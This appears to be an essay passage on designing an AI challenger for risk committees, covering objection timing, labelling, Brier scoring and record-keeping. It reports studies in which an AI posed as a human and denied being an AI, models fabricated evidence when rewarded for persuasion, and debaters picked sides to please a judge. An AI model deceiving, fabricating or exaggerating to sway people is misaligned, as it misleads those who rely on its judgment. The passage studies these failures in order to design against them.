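The operations director replies that the records for one region transferred without trouble. The member who wrote 70% then mentions that the supplier has twice postponed the full rehearsal, which she had assumed everyone knew. The committee writes in its answer that one region worked and the full rehearsal still has no date. Members privately revise to 85%, 80%, 75%, 75% and 65%, and the committee reports the median of 75%. The AI moves to 65%, citing the regional transfer, and the log keeps both its original and revised figures. If the AI had jumped to 85% without citing anything new,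 the log would show that it had simply given in.

If the system is late, the committee's penalty for this claim falls from 0.81 to 0.56, and if it is on time, the penalty rises from 0.01 to 0.06. The result of one project is therefore almost no evidence of whether the AI helped. The more immediate benefit may be that the committee now knows which fact to find out and can insist on a date for the rehearsal.

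### Questions, timing and silence

The AI could have asked "Has anyone rehearsed the full transfer?" instead of objecting. Lee and colleagues had their AI ask questions because earlier research suggested that questions prompt more critical thinking than ready-made counterarguments. But one participant found the questions arbitrary and unconnected to the discussion. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), AI-generated questions seemed to help people focus on the main considerations but reduced their trust in the AI. That loss of trust may have been healthy if the questions exposed real limitations.

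It makes sense for the AI to ask a question when the members probably hold the missing fact, and to offer a counterargument when it holds the fact itself, as with the 11 projects out of 20. Asking only questions has another drawback, because the AI then never makes a claim that a scorer could find wrong.

Members' estimates should be private, but the AI should usually challenge the group publicly. If it gives each member a different argument, nobody can check whether it is consistent, and members can't answer it together. However, Córdova and colleagues cite earlier research in which private nudges worked better than public ones, and a private reminder to a quiet member seems harmless.

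Existing systems time their messages by rules of thumb. Lee's AI spoke after every eight messages so that each of four people could comment about twice in between. Córdova's team used a scoring guide and pilot conversations to set the threshold for its facilitator to speak. In this protocol, the AI makes its main challenge after the first private estimates and before the group has agreed, because groups seem to discount advice more once they have agreed. After that, the AI should speak only if a new fact changes its estimate or the committee has not answered its objection. Chiang's advocate sometimes repeated itself, which Lee's system tried to avoid by comparing each new message with earlier ones.

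When an AI challenger stays silent, the committee can't tell whether it agrees, knows too little or has crashed. If its estimate is 88% and it sees no reason to object, it should say both. If the file contains too little information for an estimate, the AI should say that too. Random abstention made self-rated experts more receptive, but a committee would be right to resent an AI that withheld useful information to seem more agreeable.

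The size of gap that justifies an objection is a matter of judgment. A threshold of 15 points is a reasonable start, because smaller gaps may mostly reflect variation between runs of the model. The committee can adjust the threshold once it has some scores.

### Opposition by instruction or by estimate

*RedDebate* (2025), a system in which AI agents debate one another to produce safer answers, includes an agent instructed to disagree with its targets "regardless of their correctness". Only this agent's arguments can give the group evidence, because it would object whether or not its targets were right. The same is true of the physician whom the chair asks to object.

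An AI that reports its own estimate provides evidence both when it objects and when it doesn't. Suppose it objects to 60% of a committee's wrong claims and 15% of its right ones. An objection then divides the odds that the committee is right by four. If claims the committee makes with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, an objection should lower the probability that such a claim is right from 70% to 37%. If the AI doesn't object, the probability should rise to 83%, which is still below the committee's stated 90%.

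Assigning the AI to oppose the committee's conclusions still has advantages. It produces a case against every conclusion, including those where the AI shares the committee's mistake and would otherwise raise no objection. Even a mistaken objection can bring out facts that individual members know but haven't shared. The method doesn't require a well-calibrated AI, so a committee can use it on questions where the AI has no track record. It also spares a colleague the unpopular job of arguing against the group.

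Models may even argue better for positions they don't hold. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four language models debate moral dilemmas and contested opinions before an AI judge. They counted an answer as a model's own view if the model kept giving it when the question was repeated and reworded. When another AI compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against a model's view higher, particularly for clarity and relevance. Yet models won more debates when they argued for their own view. This resembles Nemeth's finding about sincerity, but the judge was also a language model and may have favoured those arguments because it shared many of the debaters' opinions.

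In the same experiment, models that could choose which side to defend tended to pick the one the judge seemed likely to favour, based on a description of the judge, even when it contradicted their earlier view. This is another reason for the AI to commit to a number before it learns who is on the committee or what they think. The researchers also discarded 155 of their 300 questions because at least one model changed its answer when they reworded the question. A committee should therefore put its question to the AI in several wordings. If the answers vary widely, say from 40% to 85%, the AI has no settled estimate to report.

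A committee can use both kinds of opposition if it keeps them separate. The AI gives its estimate first. If the estimate agrees with the committee's and the stakes are high, the chair can ask the AI for the strongest case against it. Members should treat the estimate as evidence and use the requested case to look for facts and arguments they had missed.

This only works if each message carries a label, though people may dismiss what they know to be an exercise, as Lee's seniors dismissed the AI. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) instead prompted its contrarian to pose as a human participant, make spelling mistakes and deny being an AI if anyone asked. On a risk committee, members would count its objections as a colleague's judgment, and once they found out, they would have good reason to distrust everything else it had posted.

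*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) offers a better example. Its participants learned that the AI had prepared counterarguments to either answer to a moral dilemma and had not concluded that their answer was wrong. A committee could use nearly the same words to describe an AI assigned to argue the opposing side.

Labels do not guarantee that people will weigh a message properly. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers chose sponsored products 55.5% of the time when a chatbot promoted them, despite a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand. This was only slightly less than without the label, and about twice the 26.8% for a chatbot that only listed the sponsored items first.

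### The danger of rewarding persuasion

Research on AI persuasion suggests that it would be a mistake for an organisation to choose the challenger that changes the most minds.

The largest study is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Instructions to provide facts and evidence made the models 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade, but also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With those instructions, 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system designed to be as persuasive as possible made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in the average condition. That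 is six to seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

The falsehoods were probably a by-product of the volume. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it did not become more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI also beat elite competitive debaters, by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. The advantage disappeared when the researchers restricted the AI to messages of human length at human speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Listeners could barely detect inaccuracy, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

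This is the main reason for limiting the challenger to one short objection. The limit will probably make it less persuasive, but five busy people can check one claim about a rehearsal, not 37. They may also need to repeat the exercise, because the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later.

Persuasive skill also increases an AI's effect on people's accuracy, whether the AI is right or wrong. In the quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised people's accuracy more than human persuaders did when arguing for right answers, and lowered it more when arguing for wrong ones.

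Training a model to change minds can make it dishonest. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small language model played the prosecutor, and a larger one played a juror who reported a probability of guilt. The researchers rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for raising that probability. With a juror who started at 10%, one model's average gain rose from 49 to 86 points during training, and its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

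The models fabricated evidence more often with this stubborn juror than with one who started at 50%, which is worrying because an overconfident panel is also stubborn. They also became worse at recognising their own fabrications, so asking the challenger to check its own work is not enough. The best results came from combining guidance on honest strategies, a few clean examples and penalties for dishonest ones. However, the juror was an AI, and people may react differently to invented evidence.

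Instructing an AI to be truthful helps in some circumstances. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. Without such an instruction, it raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. In a later sample, where GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points and lowered it by 11.0. The instruction therefore removed most of the AI's ability to promote conspiracy theories but little of its ability to reduce belief in them.

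El and Zou (2025) report a less encouraging result in *Moloch's Bargain*. When they optimised models to win simulated sales, votes and online engagement, deception increased despite explicit instructions to stay truthful. The two results are compatible if the instruction works on an ordinary model but becomes less effective once training rewards winning. An organisation can create a mild version of that pressure without training a model, by trying ten prompts and keeping the one that changed the committee's views most.

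### How to score a challenger

The AI's own blind estimates should have their own Brier score. If the AI believes that a claim has probability q and reports p, its expected penalty is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest when p equals q, so the AI does best by reporting what it believes. Rewarding it for improving the *committee's* score would give it a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the AI believes 60%, and the committee moves 30% of the way from its 90% toward whatever the AI reports. An honest report brings the committee only to 81%, while a report of 0% brings it to 63%, much closer to what the AI believes. Exaggeration might work for a while, since an overcautious display helped the novices in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*. But the committee would eventually, and rightly, learn to discount the AI's numbers.

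The change in the committee's Brier score is still the right way to judge the arrangement as a whole. Suppose the committee assesses 40 claims in a year and initially gives each a 90% probability of coming true. The AI objects to 16, and the members lower those to 60%. Eight of the 16 come true, as do 20 of the other 24. The committee's score improves from 0.25 to 0.19.

Only some of that is evidence of the AI's good judgment. An AI that objected to everything would have lowered confidence in all 40 claims to 60% and improved the score to 0.22, because the committee was overconfident. Better evidence of its judgment is that only half of the challenged claims came true, compared with 83% of the others. Members might also have improved by thinking again. To test this, the committee could randomly choose half of its claims for the AI to challenge and let members revise the rest after an ordinary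 discussion.

False alarms need a careful definition. Eight of the 16 challenged claims came true, but the AI had said only that 90% was too high, not that the claims would fail. Lowering a claim's probability from 90% to 60% adds 0.15 to the penalty if the claim comes true and subtracts 0.45 if it does not, so the objections reduce the average penalty as long as fewer than three quarters of the challenged claims come true. If the real rate were 75% and the claims were independent, eight or fewer of 16 would come true only about 3% of the time. A committee that judges six claims a year will have to pool its results with others or wait a long time to collect this much evidence.

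For yes-or-no decisions, the scorer should also count the right answers that the committee abandoned. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes two useful measures. Relative AI reliance is a person's rate of switching when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is their rate of holding firm when they were right and the AI was wrong. If a committee switched in six of the ten cases where only the AI was right, and held firm in seven of the eight where only the committee was right, it gained six right answers and abandoned one.

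Both measures require an answer recorded before the AI spoke, which 20 of the 22 studies collected. The measures leave out cases where the committee and the AI agreed from the start, so they don't penalise a challenger for reassuring a mistaken committee. The scorer should list those cases separately. Expert committees also have few results to compare theirs with, because 20 of the studies used novices.

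### Control, records and responsibility

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for "effective challenge" of banks' models by people with expertise, independence, and organisational standing and influence. These criteria are also useful for AI challengers, although the guidance concerns people who challenge models and, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, excludes generative and agentic AI. An AI may have the expertise and, with some care, the independence, but its standing and influence have to come from the people who run it.

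The committee's chair should not control the AI's prompt, because adding one sentence about being constructive could make the AI sycophantic. An audit team or someone else outside the committee could control it, and members could read but not edit it. Whoever controls the prompt should also record the model version, since one version's track record can't be assumed to apply to the next. The AI's first estimate should go to whoever receives the committee's conclusion, along with the committee's own figure and its written reply to the AI. Access to leaders is not enough on its own, as the head of Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit discovered, but a leader who has to sign a reply will find it harder to overlook a warning.

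The log should contain the AI's blind estimate, the documents it read, and each revision with its reason. A company's lawyers may dislike a file in which the AI gave 60% to a project that later failed, but deleting the file would remove evidence of how good the AI's estimates are. Members' private estimates are more sensitive, because people who expect their boss to read their numbers will write safe ones. The scorer can store these estimates under codes, though it may still be easy to identify members of a five-person committee.

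Confidentiality limits what the AI can do. Córdova and colleagues point out that their facilitator helped groups even though it had no access to the candidates' ratings, so such a system might suit organisations that don't want to share sensitive data. But it read the entire chat, where members disclosed those ratings, and a real committee's conversation may be as confidential as its files. An AI without the files also has little basis for an estimate. The organisation can run the model on its own systems, or it can supply only past records and a summary, which would weaken the AI's challenge.

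A participant in Lee and colleagues' experiment wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision. The committee has to be responsible, because it has the authority to decide and can explain its decision afterwards. The minutes should therefore give the members' own reasons, and should not cite the AI's agreement or objection as one.

A slower risk is that members will leave dissent to the AI. Córdova's team warns that groups could lose the ability to organise themselves without such tools, and the member who knew about the postponed rehearsal might one day assume that the AI will raise it. The AI might instead make members more willing to dissent. One of Lee's participants felt less conspicuous because the AI was disagreeing too. These were single sessions between strangers, so they can't show which effect would be stronger over several years. A committee can watch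 for the problem by tracking how widely members' first private estimates differ and how many objections they raise in the meetings held without the AI for scoring purposes.
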